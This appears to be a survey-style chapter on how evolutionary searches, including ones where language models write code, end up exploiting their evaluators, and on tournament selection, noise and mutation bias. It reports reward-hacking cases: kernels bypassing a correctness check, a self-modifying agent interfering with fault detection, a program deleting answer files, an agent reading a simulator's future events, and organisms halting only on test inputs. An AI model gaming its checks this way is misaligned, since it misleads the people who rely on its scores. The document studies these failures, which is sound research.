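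If the winner would still win with an evaluator that worked exactly as the researcher believed it did, the score is wrong; otherwise, the evaluator is faulty. The two faults need different repairs. A more accurate simulator would stop the twitching swimmers, but the towers would still win by falling, even with perfect physics. Rewriting the fitness function would do little about the swimmers, because any reward for speed would favour free energy.

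Here are four more cases from the collection, sorted by that test:

| What the researchers wanted | What they scored | What evolved | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks that learn which objects are poisonous | Eating food and avoiding poison | Networks that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and refusing | Wrong score: food and poison always came in alternating order |
| A repaired sorting program | Whether the numbers in the output were in order | A program that always returned an empty list | Wrong score: an empty list counts as being in order |
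| Software to brake an aircraft landing on a carrier | Low mechanical stress | A braking force so huge that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded zero | Faulty evaluator |
| Low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | Energy, according to a physics model | All the atoms at the same point in space | Faulty evaluator |

The researchers in the first case became suspicious because the best networks had almost no connections, and they solved the problem by shuffling the objects. In the carbon project, the physicists patched their model, but the next winning solution violated a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

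A misspecified fitness function is not always easy to distinguish from a faulty model. In the carbon atom case, energy was the right thing to score, but the model calculated it wrongly. Lehman and colleagues still class the case as a misspecified fitness function, and one could say that the physicists forgot to forbid overlapping atoms.

One case is especially relevant to evolving honest agents. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with mutations, and wanted to stop them from also evolving to reproduce faster. After each mutation, the program measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then started to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those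 inputs.

Ofria made the test inputs random, like those in the main environment. Organisms then evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by chance. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each family line and removing any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors. The organisms evolved behaviour that looks like deception without any awareness of the test, because mutants that happened to halt on the test inputs survived more often.

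### The AI CUDA Engineer

Similar failures occur when language models write the mutations. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Sakana AI announced in February 2025 for speeding up kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on graphics chips. Language models wrote four new kernels at a time, after seeing up to five earlier ones that worked. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with that of PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and then timed the kernel. Sakana wanted kernels that would be useful in practice, and it scored them by their speed-up over PyTorch on 250 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark.

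Sakana announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Clark (2025) reported in the newsletter *Import AI 401* that, within days, a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found them bogus. They exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator to bypass the correctness check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a weakness in KernelBench that would allow something similar. The benchmark ran the PyTorch version before the new kernel, so the kernel could return the PyTorch version's answer without calculating anything.

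Sakana acknowledged the problem and tightened the evaluator, but was vague about how often the exploit had occurred. The company wrote of "a number of cases" in the public statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), and of "a small percentage" in the corrected report.

The corrected report still included claimed speed-ups of at least 50 times for some operations, such as multiplication by a diagonal matrix and certain 3D convolutions. Later that year, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) described a different problem with these results.

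A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except along one diagonal, so multiplying by it only scales each row of the other matrix by one number. The benchmark's PyTorch code performed the full multiplication, including the zeros, and a kernel that skipped them was 51 times faster. One of the convolution tasks included a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. Each list in this task contained a single number, so the softmax always gave 1, whatever the convolution produced. An evolved kernel filled in the 1 directly and was 124 times faster than PyTorch.

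Both kernels give the right answer, so the fault was in the score. Speed relative to PyTorch is a poor measure of usefulness if the PyTorch code is needlessly slow or the calculation is pointless.

Lange and colleagues listed more than 80 of the 200 tasks they examined as flawed. The February report had highlighted four kernels from the benchmark's second level, whose tasks combine several operations, and all four were for tasks on that list. Leaving out the flawed tasks cut the average speed-up of a newer version of the system from 3.13 to 1.49. If the two kernels above counted towards the 3.13 average, they contributed almost 0.9 of it, since (51 + 124) / 200 ≈ 0.87. A median is much harder to inflate in this way, and the median in the corrected February report was only 1.34 across all 250 tasks.

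Lange and colleagues may have listed too many PyTorch versions as inefficient, because they relied on a language model to judge them. They note that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found only about 40 problematic tasks in KernelBench.

The replacement benchmark tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting weights, and measures its running time in more than one way. The best speed-ups on this benchmark were about 2.5 times. But the search still optimised speed for one input size, and the evolved kernels for two simple operations did worse at sizes not used in selection. The kernels for a more complex operation kept their advantage.

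### Impossible functions in AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems, and their attempt at the first one went wrong.

The problem concerns how much a function f overlaps with a shifted copy of itself. The aim is to find a function whose smallest overlap, over all shifts t between 0 and 1, is as large as possible for its size. The score to maximise is therefore

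min over t of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)².

The best known function scored about 0.37, and mathematicians had already proved that none could score above 0.411.

The evaluator estimated these integrals numerically, from the function's values at a limited number of points. If a program checks 100 points, for example, a function that equals 1 at exactly those points and 0 everywhere else appears to have a positive area, although its true area is zero. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and Georgiev and colleagues report that it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. Sims's swimmers exploited much the same fault three decades earlier.

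Georgiev and colleagues write that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions made of flat pieces of equal width. A computer can calculate the overlaps of these functions exactly, so the restriction would close the loophole without changing the scoring formula. With the same restriction, AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds on several closely related problems.

Terence Tao, who co-wrote the paper, said in a 2025 blog post about the project that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding exploits in the verification code. One task was to find a polygon in which every vertex is equally far from four others. The first verifier was too loose about which distances counted as equal. A rule like that can accept degenerate answers, such as vertices so close together that the distances between them all look the same.

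An evaluator is even less safe if the agents can change it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps versions that do well on programming tests. Its developers reported in 2025 that one version had raised its score by interfering with how they detected a fault, without fixing the fault. Lehman and colleagues describe a cruder example from automated program repair. The evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files, until one program deleted the files. The evaluator then had nothing to compare and gave every program a perfect score.

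### Surprising winners that met the aim

A winning individual that behaves strangely isn't necessarily bad. Lehman and colleagues define surprise by the experimenter's expectations, and those expectations are sometimes wrong.

Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution for a multiplexer, a device that selects one of several input signals and passes it on. The solution had fewer rules than the task seemed to need, so the researchers suspected a bug in the fitness calculation. They tested the solution on every possible input, and it was right every time. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

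In another project, researchers wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage. They evolved the fastest gait they could for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They expected to find no gait in which the feet never touched the ground, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This gait could be useful if the robot's feet broke.

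Some other examples are less clear. Grabowski and colleagues rewarded digital organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalised them for stepping off it. The organisms couldn't sense the end of the trail, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the end. Lehman and colleagues count this as a legitimate solution, and it is for that trail. But the organism would stop too early on a longer trail, so its step counting is an artefact if the target concept was following trails in general.

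AlphaEvolve's results also show that a winner's appearance is a poor guide to whether it is valid. On one of the related problems, AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound from about 0.902 to 0.961 with a step function of 50,000 pieces, so irregular that it is hard to plot. The function looks as suspicious as those that exploited errors in the integration, but it is valid. A search that exploits an evaluator's weaknesses can still do excellent work once they are removed. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 23 of the 67 problems and matched it in 36.

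### How often it happens

These stories are not evidence of how common such failures are, because Lehman and colleagues advertised for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 and chose the ones they liked best. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. Lehman and colleagues think that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises people. That claim covers only surprising runs, and most runs may not be surprising.

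The collection could also understate how common the problem is. In most of these cases, someone investigated because the result was absurd: a tenfold improvement in jumping, a nearly perfect landing system after almost no evolution, a kernel 100 times faster than PyTorch. Researchers would probably have reported an exploit that raised a score by only 5% as a real improvement.

To measure how often high scores miss the aim, researchers need to check every run, including the unremarkable ones, with a second score that the agents can't optimise. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does this for thousands of attempts by coding agents to speed up programs, including kernels. Its results apply only to that kind of task, because an evaluator for kernels has very different weaknesses from one for cooperation.

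In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey of agents that update themselves, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that exploits in these systems reinforce themselves and spread through evolutionary feedback loops. They are mainly concerned with attacks by outsiders. In their case study, all 40 attacks they tried on one system persisted as it evolved, but these involved flaws that somebody had planted. Applied to the fitness function, their argument would imply that a population converges on a flaw once one member finds it by chance.

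Some of the recorded cases show convergence on an exploit. AlphaEvolve exploited the integration method every time. During the development of the video game *NERO*, robots consistently evolved a wiggle that let them walk up walls because of a bug in the game engine. In the case of the deleted answer files, one program broke the evaluator for all the programs, so many perfect scores appeared at once, and from then on selection no longer favoured good programs over bad ones. This looks like convergence too, but the other programs hadn't inherited the exploit.

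A search can converge on a flaw in its score, but this is far from automatic. Krcah's first score had an obvious flaw, yet it only occasionally produced motionless towers, and most of the creatures jumped. Sakana found the memory exploit in only a small share of its kernels, even though the system archived successful kernels and used them as examples for new tasks, so an exploit could spread. Convergence probably depends on how easily a mutation can produce the exploit, how much more the exploit scores than a solution that does the intended task, and how strongly the search favours high scorers.

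## What tournament selection does to the result

The tournament size, k, sets the selection pressure and so affects how fast the population evolves. It also determines how long an agent with a slightly lower score stays in the population, and when scores are noisy, it can determine which kind of agent wins.

### How many copies an agent gets

To produce a new generation of n agents, the program holds n tournaments and copies the winner of each. Goldberg and Deb note in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (1991) that one practical advantage is that separate processors can each run their own tournaments without knowing the scores of the whole population.

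The program can draw agents for a tournament with replacement, so that the same agent may fill two places, or without replacement, so that all k agents are different. In tournaments of two, it can also let the better agent win only with probability p, between 0.5 and 1, which makes selection weaker than if the better agent always won.

The top agent wins every tournament it enters. Without replacement, it enters each one with probability k/n, so over n tournaments it can expect n × k/n = k copies. With replacement the expected number is

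n × (1 − (1 − 1/n)^k),

which is slightly lower. In a population of 50 with k = 7, it comes to 6.6 copies instead of 7. In the probabilistic version, the top agent gets about 2p copies.

Small and large tournaments differ mostly in how many copies mid-ranked agents get. The 25th best of 50 agents gets about one copy on average when k = 2, the same as if the program ignored scores, and 0.12 when k = 7.

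Another measure of the pressure is how much better the parents score than the population. If scores follow a bell curve, the average parent scores I standard deviations above the population's average, where I, the selection intensity, is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It rises quickly at first and then slowly, from 0.56 at k = 2 to 1.03 at k = 4 and 1.35 at k = 7.

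Blickle and Thiele (1995) also calculated the loss of diversity, which is the share of agents that leave no copies. In a large population, about 37% of agents leave none even when k = 1, purely by chance, which is where drift comes from. The same kind of calculation gives about 43% at k = 2 and 67% at k = 7.

### How quickly one agent takes over

Takeover time is the number of generations the best agent needs to fill the population when the program only selects and never mutates. Let q be the share of agents that are not copies of the best one. A tournament produces another non-copy only if all k of the agents it draws are non-copies, so the share in the next generation is q^k. Starting from a single copy of the best agent and repeating this step, Goldberg and Deb get a takeover time of approximately

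(ln n + ln ln n) / ln k.

For 50 agents, the top of this fraction is 3.91 + 1.36 = 5.28.

| Tournament size | Copies of the best agent | Copies of the 25th best | Selection intensity | Takeover time (generations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 7.6 |
| 4 | about 4 | 0.5 | 1.03 | 3.8 |
| 7 | about 7 | 0.1 | 1.35 | 2.7 |

These times are very short compared with the hundreds of generations in a typical run. Roulette-wheel selection, where an agent's chance of reproducing is proportional to its score, is far slower. If 50 agents have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, Goldberg and Deb's formula for roulette gives about 195 generations. Roulette slows down because the survivors' scores become similar as the low scorers disappear, which shrinks the best agent's advantage. In a tournament, the best agent keeps its advantage even when its lead is small.

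That works against an agent that is closer to the target concept but scores slightly lower. In the earlier team example, the weighted sum gives 0.40 to an agent that only helps and 0.375 to the ideal agent, which helps and checks equally. Suppose a population of 50 contains one of each, and every other agent scores lower. With k = 7, the expected number of ideal agents rises from 1 to 6 in the first generation and 12 in the second, then falls to almost zero in the third. Ideal agents spread at first because they beat nearly every other agent, and they disappear once most tournaments contain a pure helper. With k = 2 this happens more slowly, and ideal agents peak at about 13 in the fifth generation and are nearly gone by the eighth.

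Tournament selection would give the same result if the ideal agent scored 0.3999. Under roulette selection, the size of the score gap matters, so pure helpers would gain on ideal agents by only 6.7% per generation and be just 1.7 times as common after eight generations.

A smaller k keeps the better agent in the population for longer, but doesn't change the eventual winner here. The extra time gives a researcher who occasionally measures reliable help directly a few more chances to notice that agent, and gives mutation more chance to improve on its design before it disappears.

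The agent that takes over the population may not be the best possible one. Goldberg and Deb stress that their takeover formula describes choosing the best from a fixed set, and they use it to estimate when mutation becomes the main source of anything new. If takeover happens too early, the whole population descends from whichever agent was ahead at the start. They call this premature convergence, and one of their suggestions is to start with weak selection and strengthen it gradually.

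*On Proportions of Fit Individuals in Population of Evolutionary Algorithm* (2015) makes a case for strong selection, though. It proves that, under certain conditions and with a large enough population, larger tournaments increase the expected share of fit agents in every generation. The best tournament is then infinitely large, so that only the top agent reproduces. One crucial condition is that mutation is monotone, meaning that fitter parents are always at least as likely as less fit ones to have offspring above any given fitness level. This fails when a mediocre agent is one mutation away from an excellent design and the current leader isn't. "Fit" here means high-scoring, so in the team example the theorem only implies more pure helpers.

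### Why rescaling the score changes nothing

*Kinetic description and convergence analysis of genetic algorithms for global optimization* (2023) divides selection methods into fitness-based ones, which use the scores themselves, and rank-based ones, which use only their order. Roulette is fitness-based and tournaments are rank-based. With replacement and no ties, the probability that the r-th best of n agents wins a tournament is

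((n − r + 1)^k − (n − r)^k) / n^k,

and no score appears anywhere in this formula. Even the probabilistic versions of the tournament work this way. *Equivalence of Probabilistic Tournament and Polynomial Ranking Selection* (2008) proves that they are all equivalent to assigning each rank a fixed probability from a polynomial.

Suppose two agents score 2 and 1. Under roulette-wheel selection, the first has a 67% chance of being the parent. Squaring both scores raises that chance to 80%, while adding 10 to each original score lowers it to 52%. In a tournament, neither change makes any difference. *Evolutionary algorithm-based analysis of gravitational microlensing lightcurves* (2012), which uses tournaments to fit astronomical data, notes that the search performs identically with any two fitness functions that rank the candidates in the same order.

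With tournament selection, some arbitrary choices don't affect the result. Suzuki and Arita used roulette selection to evolve personalities, so an agent that averaged 4 points per round was four times as likely to reproduce as one that averaged 1. If they had added 10 points to every payoff, the prisoner's dilemma would have been the same game, but the first agent would have been only 1.27 times as likely to reproduce as the second. With tournaments, the extra points would have had no effect.

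Tournaments also limit the effect of an abnormally high score. If an agent gets a million points through a scoring bug, roulette-wheel selection would pick it almost every time, but tournament selection gives it only about k copies. If the bug was a one-off, those copies then compete on their normal scores. If agents can inherit the exploit, tournaments only delay its spread through the population by a few generations.

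The drawback is that a researcher can't repair a bad ordering by rescaling the fitness scores. Squaring the weighted sum, taking its logarithm or stretching it near the top would all leave the pure helper ahead of the ideal agent. The product of helping and checking works because it ranks the agents differently.

Rescaling can change the result unless it comes last, after the program has combined everything into a single number. For example, an agent that scores 5 in both of its games has a better average than one that scores 9 and 0, but if the program squares each game's score before averaging, the second agent wins by 40.5 to 25.

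### What noise does to a tournament

Miller and Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, worked out how much evaluation noise weakens a tournament. In a model of this kind, a measured score is the agent's true fitness plus a random error. Let σ_F be the standard deviation of true fitness in the population and σ_N that of the error. The parents' measured scores are, on average, I × √(σ_F² + σ_N²) above the population's mean. Only a fraction σ_F² / (σ_F² + σ_N²) of that lead is real, since the rest is luck that the children don't inherit. The parents' true advantage is therefore

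I × σ_F² / √(σ_F² + σ_N²).

If the noise is as large as the real differences between agents, the advantage falls by 29%, and a tournament of seven selects slightly less effectively than a noiseless tournament of four. If the noise is twice as large as those differences, a tournament of seven is only a little better than a noiseless tournament of two. Scoring each agent on four games instead of one halves the noise, σ_N, and recovers much of the loss.

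On a simple task, counting the ones in a string of bits, Miller and Goldberg's model accurately predicted how fast the search converged for a wide range of tournament sizes and noise levels.

A researcher could also compensate for noise by raising k, but this reduces diversity, which the formula doesn't take into account. Even with noisy measurements, a tournament of seven gives about seven copies to the agent with the highest measured fitness and leaves two-thirds of the population without any. The search loses diversity as fast as it would without noise, but improves fitness less.

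The problem gets worse towards the end of a run because selection makes the agents more alike, so σ_F shrinks while σ_N often stays the same. Once the noise is five times as large as the real differences, the parents' true advantage is a fifth of what it would be without noise. Tournaments then choose parents almost at random, and this is usually when the researcher picks the best individual.

### The selection rule helps define "best"

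In Miller and Goldberg's model, noise slows the search without changing its direction, because the errors are equally large for every agent. But when some behaviours are riskier than others, it isn't obvious whether the best agent is the one with the highest average score or the one that most often does well.

In *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011) prove that the result depends on the selection rule, assuming an infinite population without mutation.

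| Selection rule | Which agent takes over |
|---|---|
| Roulette | The one with the highest average score |
| Truncation, which copies only the top-scoring fraction θ | The one with the highest score at its own top-θ mark (for θ = 0.5, the highest median) |
| Tournaments of two | Possibly none, because the population can cycle for ever |

Goschin and colleagues illustrate this with a dice game called Die4. A player rolls a die repeatedly, adding up the numbers, and can stop at any time. Rolling a 4 ends the game with a score of zero. An agent's genome is a single number, the total at which it stops.

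Among the 64 possible genomes, those that stop at 17 or 18 have the highest average score, and the one that stops at 11 has the highest median. The one that stops at 42 usually scores zero, but its best 10% of games are better than any other genome's. A researcher measuring how cautious evolved players are would therefore get an answer of about 17 with roulette selection, 11 with truncation at 50% and 42 with truncation at 10%, even though the game and the scoring are the same.

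Simulations with finite populations mostly agreed with these predictions. Truncation at 50% reliably found the predicted winner with just 200 agents, but truncation at 10% needed more than 1,000 and gave very erratic results with fewer than 400.

Tournaments of two can fail to settle on one type of player when the types beat each other in a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. A player that stops at 16 beats one that stops at 10 in 53.5% of comparisons, the one that stops at 10 beats one that stops at 22 in 54.8%, and the one that stops at 22 beats the one that stops at 16 in 50.4%. In a population of these three types, each type's share rises and falls in turn, so the result depends on when the run ends, as it does for agents scored against their current rivals.

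Tournament size also matters here, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an honest negotiator always earns 5 points, while a bluffer earns 10 points 30% of the time, when the bluff works, and 0 otherwise, for an average of only 3. In a population with equal numbers of each, bluffers win 40% of tournaments of two, so their share falls and honest agents eventually take over. In tournaments of seven, one successful bluff is enough to win, so bluffers win 68% of the time and eventually take over instead.

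Roulette selection would favour the honest agents, because they average 5 points and the bluffers average 3. But if the researcher squared each score first, the averages would be 25 for the honest agents and 30 for the bluffers, so the bluffers would win under roulette selection too.

Averaging over more games fixes this example. Over 20 games, a bluffer's average exceeds 5 less than 2% of the time, and honest agents win with either tournament size. This helps only if the researcher cares about the average. Someone studying behaviour in a single high-stakes negotiation might not want to average out the risk.

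### Tests of different tournament sizes

Takeover formulas ignore mutation, so it's useful to look at full runs. Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria (2022), in *Diagnostic metrics for characterizing selection schemes*, designed artificial tasks that each test one ability of a selection method. A genome is 100 numbers that start near 0 and can each rise to 100 through small mutations. They ran each setting 50 times, with 512 agents for 50,000 generations.

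An online supplement, *Chapter 3 Tournament selection*, compares nine tournament sizes from 2 to 512. These are the average results for three of them:

| Task | k = 2 | k = 8 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve all the numbers, in any order: generations needed | 10,960 | 5,449 | 2,766 |
| Improve them in a fixed order: generations needed | over 50,000 | 27,014 | 11,209 |
| Only the largest number counts: different solutions kept, out of 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
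| Many paths, of which only one leads to the top: best score, out of 100 | 49.7 | 55.5 | 55.9 |

Large tournaments are much faster on the first two tasks, where fitness can improve steadily. The third task has 100 equally good solutions, and every run ended up with just one of them, whatever the tournament size. Small tournaments did not preserve variety here, although people often recommend them for that purpose. With 512 agents, the takeover time at k = 2 is still under 12 generations, a tiny fraction of a 50,000-generation run.

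The fourth task is the most worrying for anyone who reports a single winner. Its paths look alike at the start but have different lengths, so the population has to commit to one before there is any evidence of where it leads. Tournament size had no significant effect on the best score, which depended heavily on luck. With k = 8, runs with identical settings scored from 6 to 99.9.

A second supplement with the same title, *Chapter 3 Tournament selection*, adds valleys, where a number has to get worse before it can get better. Small tournaments are supposed to help cross them because weak selection lets some low scorers survive. The evidence is mixed. On the first task, a tournament size of k = 2 did best, but only narrowly, scoring 18.6 out of 100 against about 18.1. When the numbers had to improve in order, k = 2 did worst, scoring 5.6 against 8.3 for k = 512.

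In these tasks the score is the target by design and has no noise. We can therefore use them to test how well a tournament finds high scores, but not whether the high scorers have some other quality.

### Choosing between language-model agents

When a language model rewrites the agents' code, each evaluation can cost money. *RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) compared several ways to select agents when the budget is only 1,500 evaluations.

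Their own system, also called RoboPhD, uses a different kind of tournament. In each round, three agents attempt the same 20 randomly chosen problems, and the program updates their Elo ratings, a system from chess. An agent with rating A has an expected result against one with rating B of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

and its rating then changes by 32 × (result − E), where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Beating a stronger opponent therefore earns more points. The round's winner stays for the next one, together with a newly written agent and one of the other top-rated agents. Unlike in ordinary tournament selection, the ratings carry over from round to round. The agent with the highest final rating is the reported winner.

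Borthwick and colleagues compared this with two other methods. GEPA uses Pareto selection, which keeps every candidate that is the best on at least one validation problem. Their adaptation of Autoresearch is a hill-climber that edits one agent and keeps a change only if it helps. They also tried a simpler "King-of-the-Hill" version of RoboPhD, where a champion faces one challenger at a time.

| Test | Elo tournament | King of the Hill | Hill-climbing | Pareto |
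|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 65.8% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 58.5% |
| Database queries | 64.5% | 62.1% | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| Questions about financial filings | 50.4% | 47.9% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| Cloud scheduling (cost, lower is better) | 90.7 | 88.7 | 87.6 | 89.3 |

The Elo tournament beat both outside systems on three of the four tests. But the comparison has only one result per cell, with no repeated runs or error bars, and the diagnostic tasks show how much identical runs can differ. Even for fixed agents, testing on 400 puzzles gives a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so the difference between the Elo tournament and King of the Hill in the first row is too small to show which is better.

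It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the selection rule. King of the Hill has no three-way tournament, yet it did better than the full version on two tests. RoboPhD also has a step that tests each new agent on earlier problems and revises it before it competes. Without this step, RoboPhD's score on financial filings fell from 50.4% to 41.2%, below the hill-climber's 48.2%. GEPA also called its language model without the tools for editing and running code that the other systems had.

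The hill-climber won the final comparison on cloud scheduling. In an earlier version of the test, it had found a way to read the simulator's record of future events, which gave it a cost of 85.4, better than any legitimate result. Borthwick and colleagues closed this loophole before the final comparison. They report that neither RoboPhD nor GEPA found it in more than 20 preliminary runs. Selection may explain the difference, but it's hard to know.

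Borthwick and colleagues openly accept noisy selection so that they can try more agents. They calculate that if three agents have true accuracies of 70%, 69% and 68%, the best one comes first on 20 problems 45% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice. The 45% seems to include ties for first place. RoboPhD breaks ties at random, which lowers the chance to about 37%. Elo ratings help by combining results from many rounds, but even after 30 rounds of 20 problems, the best agent ranks first only 47% of the time.

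If the researcher only wants accuracy, this hardly matters, because choosing the second-best agent lowers it by one percentage point. It matters much more if the researcher wants to study the winner's traits, because two agents with nearly the same accuracy can behave completely differently.

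## What mutation adds, and how unrewarded traits spread

A tournament only copies existing agents. New ones come from mutation, or from crossover, which recombines what two parents already have. Even random mutation influences where the population ends up, because every way of mutating a genome produces some kinds of agent more often than others. *Structural bias in population-based algorithms* (2014) uses the term "structural bias" for a search's tendency to favour some designs over others whatever the fitness function is.

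### Flipping bits

If the genome is a table of moves, a mutation flips an entry from "cooperate" to "defect" or back. Suppose a table has 16 entries, all of them "cooperate", and the program flips randomly chosen entries one at a time without any selection. After t flips, the expected share of cooperative entries is

1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2/16)^t.

This comes to 56% after 16 flips and approaches 50% with more. The population drifts towards the middle because there are 12,870 tables with exactly eight cooperative entries and only one with sixteen. An unselected table therefore tends to produce a player that cooperates in some situations and defects in others, which is easy to mistake for a subtle strategy.

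In Suzuki and Arita's control experiment, where mutation flipped moves directly, agents cooperated 50% of the time on average. Completely random tables would also average 50%, so this result isn't evidence that selection mattered a lot, although it may well have.

### Adding a random step to a number

Mutation usually changes a numeric trait by adding a small random amount. The file *evolution.rs* in VEX, an open-source library for building AI agents, is a typical example. Each agent has a text prompt and, by default, five traits named exploration, precision, creativity, skepticism and verbosity, which range from 0 to 1 and start at 0.5. A mutation adds a number between −0.2 and 0.2, with all values equally likely. (A comment in the code incorrectly calls this "Gaussian", which would mean a bell curve.) The code then clamps the result, setting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0.

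A mutation moves a trait from 0.95 to 1 if the step is between 0.05 and 0.2, and those steps make up 0.15 / 0.40 = 37.5% of the possibilities. Once the trait is at 1, it stays there in half of its mutations, because half of all steps are upward and the clamp cancels them.

If mutation continues this way without selection, about 15% of trait values end up at exactly 0 or 1. A trait that starts at 0.5 gets close to this long-run distribution after about 20 mutations. With five independent traits, more than half of all agents then have at least one trait at exactly 0 or 1. A researcher who finds that the best individual has a skepticism of 1.0 might conclude that skepticism improves fitness, even though the mutation code produces such values without selection.

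The label "skepticism" is also misleading. In VEX, this trait sets the frequency penalty, a language-model setting that makes repeated words less likely, so an agent with maximum skepticism only repeats itself slightly less.

Nordmoen, Nygaard and colleagues (2020) simulated the pile-up in *On Restricting Real-Valued Genotypes in Evolutionary Algorithms*. They spread 50,000 values evenly between 0 and 1, then mutated and clamped each one 100 times, using bell-curve steps with a standard deviation of 0.1. The values ended up heavily concentrated at the two limits, and more so with larger steps. Nordmoen and colleagues recommend "bounce-back" instead, which reflects a value into the range by the amount it overshot, so that 1.07 becomes 0.93. With this rule the values stayed evenly spread.

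The choice of rule affects the outcome of some searches more than others. Nordmoen and colleagues tried both rules on four standard test problems, and the final results clearly differed on only one. That problem had the largest mutation steps and was the only one whose best solution was away from the middle of the range. They also found that few researchers report which rule they use. Of the 37 papers at one large 2019 conference that used genomes made of real numbers, only four discussed how they kept the numbers within bounds.

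Longer genomes need this kind of repair more often. Kononova, Vermetten and colleagues (2022) note in *The importance of being constrained* that if each trait leaves its range with probability p, at least one of n traits does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With VEX's step and evenly spread traits, p is 10%. If every trait mutates, the code has to correct 41% of agents with five traits and 88% of agents with twenty. Kononova and colleagues cite a case in which up to 93% of a search method's candidates were out of range, and they ask whether the method or the repair rule was guiding the search.

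An extreme value can still be the result of selection. Clamping alone would make a trait equally likely to end up at 0 or 1, so if it reaches 1 in nearly every repeated run and almost never reaches 0, something else is pushing it up. The population's average is more informative than one agent's value. Mutation can't raise a trait that is already at 1, and lowers it by 0.05 on average. If the population's average stays close to 1 for hundreds of generations, selection is probably keeping it there.

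### Asking a language model to rewrite text

When the genome is text, a language model can mutate it. This keeps the sentence readable, which random changes to letters would not, but the researcher loses control over how large each change is. Suzuki and Arita give an example in which the model was instructed to rephrase part of a sentence in a more cooperative tone. It changed "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals" to "Collaborative spirit with a dash of self-motivation", which is close to a new personality.

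In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) tried to restore control over mutation strength by training a model to make low, medium or high-strength mutations on request. Their genomes are plain-language descriptions of how an agent should act, which the model turns into programs. In 252 evolutionary searches, this training made the size of behavioural changes match the requested strength better and made the search more efficient.

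A language model also has biases, and they accumulate when it repeatedly rewrites its own output. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky measured this in *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), using small programs that steer an agent around a grid. They had a model mutate a program 300 times in a row and kept every valid result, so selection played no part. They then counted the distinct structures that appeared, ignoring details such as whether the agent turned left or right.

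In 87% of the 150 chains, the model produced fewer than 20 structures, and many chains ended up alternating between two programs. A traditional operator, which replaces a random branch of the program with a new random one, produced about 143 structures.

The number of structures depended heavily on the wording of the request. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" gave an average of 1.7 structures in 300 mutations, while asking for "exploratory modifications" gave 140, about as many as the traditional operator. Gurkan and colleagues found such effects hard to predict, since similar prompts could produce very different results. The number also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only one structure in some chains, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225, although the team ran each of these combinations only once.

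Those were programs, and personality descriptions might behave differently. The closest evidence comes from Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, who passed human-written texts through chains of 50 rewrites by language models. They fitted a line that predicts a property of the final text from the same property of the original:

final = I + s × initial.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process pulls every text towards the value I / (1 − s), which they call an attractor. The strength of the pull is 1 − s. Suppose they measured positivity on a scale from −1 to 1 and found I = 0.4 and s = 0.2. The attractor would be at 0.5, and a single step would move a gloomy text from −0.8 to 0.24 and a cheerful one from 0.8 to 0.56.

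In the experiment, toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, fell to nearly zero very quickly. Positivity hardly changed when the models only had to rephrase the text, but it shifted more when they had to continue it or take inspiration from it. With Suzuki and Arita's mutation rate of 5%, a single line of descent goes through about 50 rewrites in 1,000 generations, the same number as in these chains. A description of a nasty character could therefore lose much of its nastiness, even if nastiness never lowered its score.

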